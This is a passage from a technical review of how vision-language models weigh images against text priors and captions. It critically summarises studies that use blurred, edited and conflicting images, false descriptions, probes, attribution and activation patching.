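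Some of the agreement may also come from the test itself. Every model received the same blurred regions, so an outline around the wrong object would have lowered the index for all of them. Questions that are easy for every model would also have lowered it, because the models answer them with high confidence.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced repetitive nonsense on 333 of the 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang excluded these responses from the accuracy figures but kept the questions in the analysis of the indices. If a model would write nonsense with or without the blur, a low index is poor evidence about how it uses images.

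### Insensitive answers and wrong answers

Low sensitivity is associated with more errors on some benchmarks but not on others. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth with the lowest indices and none wrong in the fifth with the highest. On MMVP the pattern reversed, with 15.0% wrong in the lowest fifth and 25.0% in the highest. In 10 of the 18 combinations, the model's confidence predicted errors better than any measure that included the index.

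Zhang also found 11 questions on which three models were confidently wrong and had low indices. In the six examples shown, confidence was above 99% and the index was below 0.01, and in some of them the model denied that a clearly visible object was there. For these denials, a low index is weak evidence that the model ignored the image, even though they look like the clearest cases of it. When a model has already denied that a spoon is present, blurring the spoon only makes "no" more reasonable, so the index should be low whether or not the model gave the spoon any weight. Replacing the image with one in which the spoon is larger or clearer would be a better test.

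### Whether the encoder registered the blur

A low index could mean that the vision encoder never detected the change. To check, Zhang trained a linear probe on each model's encoder. Linear probes are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, and these were trained to separate clear images from blurred ones. On 83 images with low indices, the probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the same images. Zhang infers that the encoders carry the information but that it doesn't reach the output.

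The probe result shows that the encoders registered the blur, but the inference also requires their output to contain evidence against "yes". An encoder's output could reveal that part of the picture is smooth without containing such evidence, just as a person can notice a smudge over a spoon and still know that it is a spoon. The blur also followed the object's outline, so a spoon would have left a spoon-shaped patch in its usual place beside a plate. Where the object was still recognisable, keeping the answer was correct.

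The choice of images weakens the comparison too. Zhang selected the 83 images because the output of Qwen3-VL-8B had barely changed on them, so we would expect its top answer to change rarely, and it changed on only 2.4% of them. The other five models, which played no part in the selection, changed their top answers on 6.0% to 10.8%. Those rates are still low, but the selection may have lowered them too, because the models tend to agree on which images are insensitive.

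Zhang summarises the mismatch by subtracting the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, which gives a gap of 66 to 71 points. The two figures have different baselines, so even a probe that had learned nothing would score 50% and leave a gap of 39 to 48 points.

On the comparison images, which had high indices, the probes were 86% to 91% accurate and the answers changed more often. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the blur did less damage to the low-index images. The blur would then be harder for a probe to detect and less likely to change an answer, even if no information was lost on the way to the output.

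A probe trained to detect the answer instead of the blur would be more convincing. If the probe could detect from the encoder's output that a spoon had disappeared, and the model still answered "yes", the model would have had the evidence but not used it to answer.

### Objects that are no longer there

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and removed the object each question asked about from the photograph. They did this in three ways: blackening the object's own pixels, blackening the whole rectangle around it, and using an image editor to replace it with an unrelated object. People checked the 117 pictures made in the third way. The table shows how often each model said that the original object was present.

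| Model | Original photograph | Object blackened | Rectangle blackened | Object replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94% | 67% | 46% | Not tested |

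The two blackened versions are hard to interpret. A black patch shaped like a baseball glove on a player's hand is good evidence of a glove. Even a black rectangle doesn't show what is behind it, so "yes" may be the best guess. Replacing the object is the fairer test, because the correct answer is then clearly "no". The six models tested still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time.

The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* helps narrow down the reason by reporting answers to the same kind of question when "unknown" was also an option. Given a black image, five of the seven models never said "yes" to questions whose original answer was "yes". Molmo-7B-D said "yes" to less than 1% of them, and Gemma-3-12B to 36%. On ordinary photographs that did not contain the object asked about, the six models in the replacement test wrongly said "yes" only 1% to 12% of the time.

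Neither a general habit of saying "yes" nor the mere presence of a photograph can therefore explain most of the errors on the edited photographs. The most likely explanation is the rest of the scene, since a baseball field makes a glove probable and the models did not fully correct for what had replaced the glove. Traces of the old object that the editor failed to remove could also have contributed.

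The log-odds give more detail, although the supplement does not break them down by model:

| Image | Average log-odds of "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Original photograph | 4.56 |
| Object blackened | 2.20 |
| Rectangle blackened | 1.14 |
| Object replaced | 1.05 |
| Black image | −0.14 |

If the black image fairly measures the text prior, the original photograph added 4.7 to the log-odds of "yes". Blackening the object removed half of this increase, so the object's own pixels mattered a great deal. Replacing the object removed three quarters. The remaining quarter still favoured "yes", although the edited photograph should have made "yes" less likely.

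Another experiment in the study is weaker evidence of shallow image use. When Lan and colleagues blackened three quarters of each photograph, the seven models still answered 76% to 81% of POPE questions correctly, compared with 94% to 98% normally. But the correct answer to about half of the questions is "no", and hiding parts of a photograph does not make an absent object appear. In the version with "unknown" as an option, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 96% of the "no" questions correctly but only 58% of the "yes" questions. A model that searched the visible quarter for the object, and answered "no" if it found nothing, would show the same pattern.

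Lan and colleagues also deleted visual tokens at random before they reached the language model. Deleting three quarters of them lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about three points. The remaining tokens could still contain information about the glove because, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, the encoder may already have spread information about each part of the picture across many tokens.

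How much the object matters also depends on the benchmark. On MME, another set of questions in the study, blackening the rectangle cut the rate of "yes" answers from 74–85% to 20–45%. The same models kept far more of their "yes" answers on POPE.

### Harder questions about the same pictures

Singla and colleagues varied the question while keeping the image the same. Each image came with a question from an existing benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three new versions of that question, using the original or simpler sub-questions, and wrote a fourth question from the image alone. All eleven models were most accurate on the original question and least accurate on the one written from the image alone, with a difference of 25 to 40 points. The table shows some of the results, including those for models that also answered without the image.

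| Model | Original question | Written from image | Original, no image | Written from image, no image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 35.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 31.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 42.0% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 3.0% |

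The models may have guessed some answers to the original questions from their wording, but losing that ability explains only a small part of the fall. The last two columns show that Qwen3.5-9B lost 27 points between the two kinds of question with the image, but only about 5 without it. Wording could still help in combination with an image, for example by indicating where to look, and a test without the image would not detect that.

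The image-written questions are harder, which probably explains much of the fall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was prompted to write "extremely challenging" questions that needed complex reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5 on average, compared with about 2.50 for the originals. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied with these questions, compared with 12% to 22% for the other new versions. Scored against the corrected answers, Gemini got only 35.9% of its own questions right.

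The researchers also gave the models worked examples about the same image. For questions built from sub-questions, using those sub-questions and their answers as the examples raised accuracy by an average of 18 points or slightly more. Singla and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had failed to assemble the visual evidence. But the examples put some of that evidence into words, so the gain could also mean that the models could detect the details but used text more readily.

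In the study, the benefit of an image depended heavily on the question. Having the image raised Phi-4 Multimodal's accuracy by 45 points on the original questions but by only 7 on questions written from the image. The model could have used the images for the second set and still gained little because it misread details or made mistakes in its reasoning.

### Estimating size with and without a photograph

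A model can know roughly how tall a microwave is without seeing a photograph of one, so questions about size come with a useful text prior. Meivar and colleagues tested models on 331 tape measurements of objects in cluttered scenes and 10,482 from Objectron, a collection of images of nine kinds of everyday object. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10% of the true measurement. They gave ChatGPT 5.5 only the questions, and ran 12 open models both with and without the photographs.

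| System | Cluttered scenes | Objectron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, with photographs | 39.3% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT 5.5, question only | 36.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with image | 30.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, question only | 24.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with image | 30.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, question only | 20.8% | 22.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6, with image | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6, question only | 14.0% | 19.3% |

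On the cluttered scenes, ChatGPT without the photographs beat every open model that had them, and came close to the one person who tried the task. On Objectron, the two largest Qwen models did better than ChatGPT. This comparison shows how well a model can do from stored knowledge, but the systems differ in much more than whether they had the image. ChatGPT may simply know more about the sizes of things than the open models do.

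Comparing each model's accuracy with and without the image is more informative about image use. The photographs of cluttered scenes added 10 points to Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy and 6 points to Qwen3.5-397B's, but made almost no difference to LLaVA-v1.6's. On Objectron, the image lowered the accuracy of a small model, granite-vision-3.3-2b, from 16.7% to 9.0%, so the photographs influenced its answers without improving its accuracy.

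These differences depend on how the experimenter removes the image. Qwen3.5-397B scored 1.2% on Objectron when given a plain grey picture instead of no picture. Compared with that score, the photographs seem to add 42 points, rather than the 13 they add compared with no picture.

The grey pictures also complicate one of the study's main conclusions, that the models use the image mostly to identify the object. On the cluttered scenes, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 33.0% when only the right object was visible on a grey background and 11.1% when only a different object was visible. Meivar and colleagues attribute the drop to the change of object, but the model scored about the same (10.3%) on a picture that was entirely grey. Part of the drop may therefore reflect the absence of the object it was asked about.

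The results better support a narrower conclusion, that Qwen3-VL-235B gained from the object's appearance but apparently not from the surroundings a person might use to judge scale. It scored about 12 points higher when shown only the right object than on the question alone, and adding the rest of the scene did not improve its score further (30.7%). InternVL3.5-241B showed a similar pattern, but Qwen3.5-397B showed the opposite, scoring 24.8% on the question alone, 23.7% with only the object visible and 30.4% with the whole scene.

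### Low weight, changing weight or coarse cues

Opportunistic use could come from a constant low weight on the image, a weight that changes between questions, or reliance on coarse cues. The replacement test in Lan and colleagues gives the best evidence for coarse cues. If a model combined everything in the edited photograph correctly and then gave the total a low weight, the log-odds of "yes" would fall below the text prior, however small the weight, because the total should favour "no". In the test, the log-odds stayed about 1.2 above the black-image level. A model that gave the scene more weight than the object in it would produce this result. The argument assumes that a black image measures the prior, but models may tend to answer "no" to black images.

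The size estimates are also consistent with Qwen3-VL-235B and InternVL3.5-241B relying on coarse cues, since their estimates improved when they could see the object but not when they could see the scene around it. The models would recognize the kind of object and use stored knowledge to estimate its size. For models such as LLaVA-v1.6, which were equally accurate with and without photographs, it is just as plausible that they give the image little weight.

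The wide variation in Zhang's indices between questions may reflect a changing weight on the image, but a constant weight would also produce it if the model's confidence, or the amount of evidence that the blur removed, differed between questions. Comparing shifts in log-odds between questions where both were similar would help to distinguish these explanations. Blurring the whole picture has a large effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, which makes a uniformly low weight unlikely and is consistent with the model often relying on something outside the queried object.

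The results of Singla and colleagues do not favour any of the three. The image helped most where the question was easiest, which matches the part of the definition of opportunistic use that concerns easy visual cues, but accuracy alone cannot show what the wrong answers were based on. These four studies leave the part about text priors largely untested, because none of them varied the strength of the prior while keeping the visual evidence equally clear.

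## When the image contradicts what the model expects

A vision-language model can answer "red" when asked the colour of a red strawberry in a photograph, whether or not it uses the image, because strawberries are usually red. If someone edits the photograph to make the strawberry blue, "red" is still the more likely answer based on text alone, so a model that answers "blue" is almost certainly using the image.

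Conflict images like this one are the most direct test of primary use. A single answer is less useful for identifying opportunistic use, because a model that gives images little weight can still follow the image when its prior is weak. Identifying it requires many images that vary in the strength of the prior and the difficulty of the visual cue.

An image can also contradict a statement in the prompt, such as a caption that calls the blue strawberry red. A caption is supposed to describe this picture, so a reader has more reason to take it seriously than a generalisation about strawberries. Conflicts with the prompt should therefore be considered separately from conflicts with general knowledge.

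### Familiar things with one detail changed

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on images of familiar subjects with one detail changed. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and added or removed stars and stripes on flags. They also altered chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

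All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the test set, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what the familiar version or the surrounding pattern would suggest.

| Subject | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Animal legs | 2.12% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% |
| Logos | 6.13% |
| Flags | 9.25% |
| Cells in patterned grids | 22.44% |
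| Chess pieces | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% |

The last row is misleading because half of the illusions in the test were unaltered. On the altered half, accuracy was 23.74%, well below the 50% expected from guessing "yes" or "no". Using that figure would lower the overall average to about 13%.

The perfect score on unaltered pictures does not show that the models can count, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without looking at its legs. The share of answers that match the familiar version is better evidence of reliance on the prior, since poor counting alone should produce more varied mistakes. But this is still ambiguous, because a model that overlooks one of five legs will also answer "four". *VLind-Bench* (2024), another set of conflict images, adds tests on the same images or statements to check whether a model has the abilities that the conflict question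 requires before it attributes a failure to the prior.

Vo and colleagues also tried to separate the explanations by removing the background from the pictures. Accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12%, but other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. The background had apparently been pushing the models towards the expected answer, but many questions remained too hard without it. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) avoids this influence when testing colour by starting from photographs of objects on white backgrounds.

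In another experiment, Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered picture. This strengthened the cue to the prior without changing the logo, and accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. The effect is small, but the experiment comes closer to testing the prior's strength than the studies of everyday photographs, which did not vary the prior separately.

Counting ability matters too. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which their developers had trained to count, averaged 36.02% and gave the expected answer less than half as often as the five main models.

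### Whether the extra leg reached the language model

A model could also miss a fifth leg because its vision encoder lost the detail. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by trying to reconstruct the image from the model's internal vectors. They collected the vectors at the image positions after the final layer of three small open models that almost always failed the questions about altered animals. They then trained a separate image generator to reconstruct pictures from such vectors, using only ordinary photographs, so it had no practice in drawing five-legged animals.

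Two people looked at the reconstructions and counted the legs. They found the altered number in 93.4% of reconstructions from one model and 97.8% from each of the other two. In smaller tests of colour, size and weight, people could recover the altered detail in 92% to 98% of reconstructions.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models had the visual information but failed to use it. The result is good evidence that the information survived, but a model can have enough information to redraw five legs without having counted them, just as a photocopier can. Colour is easier to read from the image, so having the information is much closer to having the answer.

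### Asking for both answers

WhatIfVis, the study's main benchmark, contains 3,049 conflict images in five categories: an object's setting or circumstances (such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert), its colour, the number of its parts, relative size, and relative weight on a balance. Each question has one answer that fits the image and another that fits world knowledge.

The researchers asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. Pair accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gave the higher probability to the image's answer in the first case and to the world-knowledge answer in the second. A model that always followed the image would score zero, as would one that always followed its world knowledge. A model that chose at random would score 25%.

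The six open models averaged 14.7% pair accuracy. They were right 45.7% of the time when told to consider only the image and 68.9% when told to ignore it. Given those two figures, the lowest possible pair accuracy was 14.6%. The actual average was almost that low, so the models almost never got both versions wrong. This makes it possible to calculate how often each pattern of answers occurred. The last column comes from a version of the test that stated the same false fact in a sentence instead of showing an image.

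| Pattern of answers | Evidence in an image | Evidence in a sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed both instructions | 14.7% | 43.4% |
| Preferred world knowledge both times | 54.2% | 26.1% |
| Preferred the supplied evidence both times | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| Reversed both instructions | 0.1% | 0% |

On more than half of the questions, the models preferred the world-knowledge answer even when told to consider only the image. They did so about half as often when the evidence was a sentence instead of an image. This comparison understates how much the models use images, because the sentence states the answer, while the model has to infer it from the image.

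The third row shows the opposite failure. A model answered "red" when it was told to ignore a picture of a watermelon with a red rind and asked what colour the rind usually is. The same models therefore used the image too little on some questions and too much on others.

The models tended to follow the image on colour and size but their priors on setting, count and weight. Pair accuracy was 32.8% for colour, 2.8% for count and 0.5% for weight. This fits the part of the definition of opportunistic use about easy visual cues, since colour is easier to extract than a count. But the priors may also be stronger in some categories than in others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how easy the cue is to extract.

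### Results from larger models

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested eight models on 1,469 altered images, including objects with missing parts, logos in the wrong layout, and brain scans in which the tumour region came from a different type of scan. The prompts stated what is usually true before asking about the image. The table gives results for five of the models.

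| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, altered images | Prior's answer, altered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% |

These accuracies are higher than those Vo and colleagues reported, but the tests differ too much to show that models have improved. The reminder in the prompt probably made models rely more on the prior, so they may rely on it less under ordinary wording.

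Sun and colleagues also gave the models cropped or enlarged views of the altered detail. An enlarged view raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points, and a crop raised GPT-5's by 4.5, so some of the closed models' errors probably came from difficulty finding or making out the detail. Neither view added more than half a point for any of the six open models.

Vo and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Grok-4 on a separate set of images and report similar failures. Both models date from 2025, so the results may not apply to models released in the second half of 2026.

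### A false description beside the picture

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an image contradicts a statement in the prompt. They gave ten models questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages, accompanied by text that was correct, false or irrelevant. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

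To measure which source a model followed, they used the cases where it would give one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone:

text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

The table shows results for six of the models on everyday photographs with false descriptions.

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy, with false text | Text preference ratio |
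| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. This probably explains how Qwen2-VL-7B could lose 35 points of accuracy while having a ratio close to GPT-4o's.

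The paper calls this pattern "blind faith in text", but the phrase fits some models much better than others. False descriptions of photographs hardly affected Claude Sonnet, though its ratio rose to 29.1% on mathematical questions. Models also tended to follow whichever source they were more certain about when given it alone. A careful reader would do roughly the same, and Barua and colleagues similarly found that models blend an image and a passage according to the strength of each.

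In the web-page task, the models had to identify a site's brand from a screenshot and the site's code. The researchers put a false brand name in the code, as a fraudulent site might do to avoid detection. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, but the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet did not fall.

Some models instead favor the image. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) gave four 7-billion-parameter models contradictory images and captions and told them which one to report. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption, which suggests that the image interfered with the text.

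### How difficulty changes the winner

*Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) examined whether a model's preference between picture and text changes as questions get harder. It used five kinds of conflict. In one, an equation and its graph had different roots (the points where the curve crosses zero). In another, a drawing showed two points in a network as connected, but a table of the connections implied they were not. The others concerned the curvature of functions, problems in physics and chemistry, and the positions of objects in photographs. The study counted a model's preference only on questions it had answered correctly when the picture and text agreed.

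The bias measure is the percentage of answers that follow the image minus the percentage that follow the text. It ranged from +56.8 to −74.4 across five models and five tasks, so answers did not consistently follow one source more than the other.

On several tasks, the models followed the text for easy questions and the image for harder ones. For straight lines they mostly used the equation, but they relied on the graph much more once the equation contained a square or higher power. For networks with at least 32 connections, most models followed the drawing every time. The pattern was less regular for questions about the curvature of functions, and the two Qwen models showed no steady shift there. On hard science questions, many answers were wrong even when the text and image agreed.

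"Harder" here often means that the text is harder to use. A table of connections gets longer as the network grows. A cubic equation takes more work to solve than a linear one, though its roots may still be easy to read from a graph. Megagon Labs' *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, a summary by the same researchers, gives a similar explanation for the polynomials. The stronger models, when asked which source would be easier, also tended to name the one they followed.

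The researchers' selection of questions may add to the shift. If a model could not solve a cubic equation, it could have passed the initial check only by reading the graph or guessing. Its later answers would then count as a preference for the image even though it had only one usable source. Either way, the image influenced answers most when the text was hard to use, which resembles opportunistic use. The results do not show that difficult questions make models look more carefully at images in general.

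### Images that deserve no weight

Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) show in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* why giving every image more influence isn't the solution, even if models often use images too little. They asked models to rate how concrete a word is, or how easily it brings an image to mind. These ratings concern the word in general, so a particular photograph should make no difference.

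The researchers compared the models' ratings with published human ratings, with and without a photograph retrieved to match each word. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on the seven-point scale for how easily a word evokes an image, using photographs from ImageNet.

| Model | Hard-to-picture words, no image | Hard-to-picture words, photograph | Easy-to-picture words, no image | Easy-to-picture words, photograph |
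| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 1.66 | 2.67 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| InternVL3 | 1.59 | 1.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 2.03 | 3.07 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| Pixtral | 2.68 | 2.67 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.64 | 2.34 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

For four of the five models, the photographs substantially increased the error on words that are hard to picture. They often raised the ratings, as if having a picture were evidence that a word is easy to picture. Higher ratings may also explain the small improvements on easily pictured words, whose correct ratings are high. Photographs that belonged to other words often increased the errors too, but they didn't consistently raise the ratings.

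Including a photograph could imply that it matters, so the researchers gave 50 people a similar task with 500 of the words, comparing photographs with blank white images. The photographs caused no loss of accuracy comparable to the models'. Telling the models to judge only the word partly reduced their loss.

An irrelevant image should not change the answer, even when the model gives images full weight. The models in this study treated something in the photographs as evidence when it wasn't, so giving the images more weight would have made the errors larger. Primary use therefore means letting an image influence the answer only as far as its content is relevant.

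### Rare pictures and reasonable trust in text

Five-legged pumas are rare, and a careful observer might suspect a trick of perspective or a faulty edit. If only one animal photograph in 10,000 shows an extra leg, the visual evidence has to favour five legs by about 10,000 to 1 before "five" becomes as likely as "four". A clear photograph could provide that much evidence, but a small or confusing one might not. A model could also answer "four" because it takes the question to be about the species instead of the picture.

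This objection weakens any conclusion drawn from the animal pictures alone. It also means that an accuracy of 17% on conflict images is weak evidence of how often models are wrong in ordinary use, where the prior is usually right. But misunderstanding the question can't explain why the models in WhatIfVis so often answered from world knowledge when told to consider only the image. Vo and colleagues likewise found that telling models to rely exclusively on the image helped only slightly.

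Faulty edits can't explain all the failures either. Vo and colleagues drew their flags and game boards with code, and the models still did very badly on them. The counting may have been difficult, since people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. The clearest evidence that models rely on the prior is therefore the change in accuracy when the subject's name appeared on the picture, and the preference for world knowledge under explicit instructions, rather than the high error rates on counting tasks.

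Trusting the text over an image can also be reasonable. When an equation and a graph disagree, nothing in the question shows which one is wrong, so following the equation is not a failure to use the image properly. The best response would be to point out the conflict. According to Megagon Labs, GPT-4o detected mismatches with 87.3% accuracy on the curvature task when asked to look for them, but models seldom mentioned them unless asked.

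Text often helps, too. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a correct description raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on everyday photographs from 79.5% to 92.3%. But the model followed correct and false descriptions at almost the same rate (86.3% and 85.5%), despite the warning and even though it could answer most of the questions from the image alone. Deng and colleagues did not test people on the same task, but a person who could answer from the photograph would probably not trust both kinds of description equally.

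The order of the inputs also mattered. Another model, Phi-3.5, followed the text more often when the text came before the image than when it came after. Moving the text adds no evidence, so reasonable trust in the text can't explain that difference.

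## What happens to visual information inside the model

A model may call a blue strawberry red because information about the colour never reached the language model, or because it did but the prior learned from text outweighed it. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by examining the model's activations, the vectors it computes for every token at every layer.

Li and colleagues rebuilt pictures from final-layer activations, and people could count the extra legs in them. But a model can't necessarily use everything an outside program can recover, so some of the methods below change the activations and check whether the model's answer changes. Others only measure the activations.

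### Dividing the credit between image and text

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the input tokens and the winnings are the probability of the model's output. A token's value is how much adding it changes that probability, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added.

Suppose the whole question and the whole X-ray are the only two players, with these invented probabilities of "yes":

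| Input | Probability of "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 50% |
| X-ray only | 60% |
| Question only | 80% |
| Both | 95% |

The X-ray adds 10 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after the question, so its Shapley value is 12.5. The question adds 30 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes after the X-ray, so its value is 32.5. The X-ray's share of the total is 12.5 / 45, or 28%.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, estimated the shares that text and images contributed in four models with 7 billion parameters each. They calculated the contribution of every text token and image patch, then added up the absolute values for each type of input. Text contributed more than the image in every model and task. The image contributed significantly more when the models explained an answer than when they gave it, and the difference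 was larger when the explanation came before the answer.

A text share above 50% doesn't mean that a model is guessing. For example, a model could read every X-ray perfectly but need the question to know which finding to report. It would score 50% with either input alone and 100% with both, so each input would get a value of 25 points. The image's share would be only half, even though this is primary use.

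A contribution score also doesn't show that the model used the right content. The lettering in the corner of a film counts as much as the fluid if it moves the probability equally far. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a patch that pushes the model towards a wrong answer counts as much as one that pushes it towards the right answer. The image's share also doesn't measure how far the image moved the output overall. BakLLaVA, one of the four models, rejected every sentence when asked whether sentences matched pictures in the VALSE benchmark, so it scored exactly 50%. The image could still have a sizeable share in those answers if it shifted the probabilities slightly without changing the outcome.

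The comparison between answers and explanations is more useful. Some difference is expected, since an explanation often describes the picture, but the difference means that visual detail in an explanation is weak evidence that the answer depended on it. Parcalabescu and Frank also compared the contributions token by token and found that most of the models were less consistent between answer and explanation than text-only language models.

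### Attention to the right place

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues found that later layers often attend to the right region of an image even when the model's answer is wrong. To test whether this attention could improve answers, they darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the question again. The tasks involved reading text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose in all eight models, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models encode reliable evidence but underuse it.

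For four of the eight models, however, the attention came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of a memory problem. One of them was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which had the largest gain (from 38.5% to 49.6%). That gain shows that one model's attention can help another, but it is little evidence of what LLaVA-NeXT-7B had already located. The four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

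Even those gains don't show whether the model had the information and failed to use it or never had it. A model can attend to the total on a receipt and still misread a digit. Darkening the rest of the image removes clutter, which could help the model read the digit in the first place.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

A method called the logit lens shows how an answer develops across the model's layers. It takes the activation at the last position after a chosen layer and passes it to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score for every possible next token at that depth.

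*Pixels Versus Priors* introduced a set of images of recoloured and resized objects, such as a blue strawberry. It found that models' predictions start with what they have learned about the object and shift towards what the image shows in middle-to-late layers. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) used the same images to study ten open models. For a blue banana, for example, the researchers recorded the first layer at which the score for "blue" overtook the score for "yellow" and stayed ahead. On the 493 colour conflicts, this crossover averaged 36% to 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. At the final layer, the colour in the image was ahead in 58% to 96% of cases.

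They then checked whether the failures, where "yellow" stayed ahead, had weaker visual information to begin with. They measured the distance between a model's activations for the recoloured and ordinary pictures at a layer before the crossover. The average distance for successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times that for failures. They also used linear probes on seven of the models. One tenth of the way through the network, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes' average confidence was almost the same for successes and failures.

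These results suggest that the visual difference is present early on, whether or not the model later reports it. They are weaker evidence that the colour itself is present, because the distance responds to any difference between the two pictures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attributes would be a more targeted test. Like the probes that detected blur, these might have detected that a picture had been altered without detecting "blue".

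The definition of failure may also include cases where the model went on to answer correctly. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-NeXT, the visual answer ranked between 69th and 559th among the possible next tokens, so these models were usually about to write something else, perhaps the first word of a full sentence. InternVL2-8B failed on 42% of the colour conflicts by the final-layer comparison, but in a later experiment it answered only 16.4% of a held-out subset wrong. Many of its failures may be such cases, which would make them a poor sample of how the prior overrides the image.

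The study also reports that the final gap between the two scores predicts a model's success rate (a rank correlation of 0.847 across seven models), while the distance between activations does not. The first result is almost inevitable, because a model succeeds when the gap favours the image.

### Swapping activations between two pictures

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on an image of a yellow banana and saves its activations at one layer. The experimenter then runs the model on an image of a blue banana, but overwrites some of the activations at that layer with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the overwritten activations affected the answer.

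Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this with 100 colour conflicts for each of nine models.

| Positions overwritten | Answers that changed from the image's colour to the usual one |
| --- | --- |
| Last position only | 0–1% |
| All text positions | 0–2% |
| All image positions | 51–84% |
| Every position | 60–84% |

We should expect the result in the last row at almost any layer. Once every activation comes from the picture of the yellow banana, the later layers have almost no information left about the blue one. The result therefore doesn't show that the model resolves the conflict at the crossover in particular. No answer ever changed in the opposite direction, but that is uninformative because the saved activations came from a picture with the usual colour.

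At the layers tested, the information that decides the colour is still mostly at the image positions, and it reaches the last position later. In the three larger models, overwriting the image positions changed as many answers as overwriting everything. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it changed only 70% as many, so some of the information may already have been copied into the text positions.

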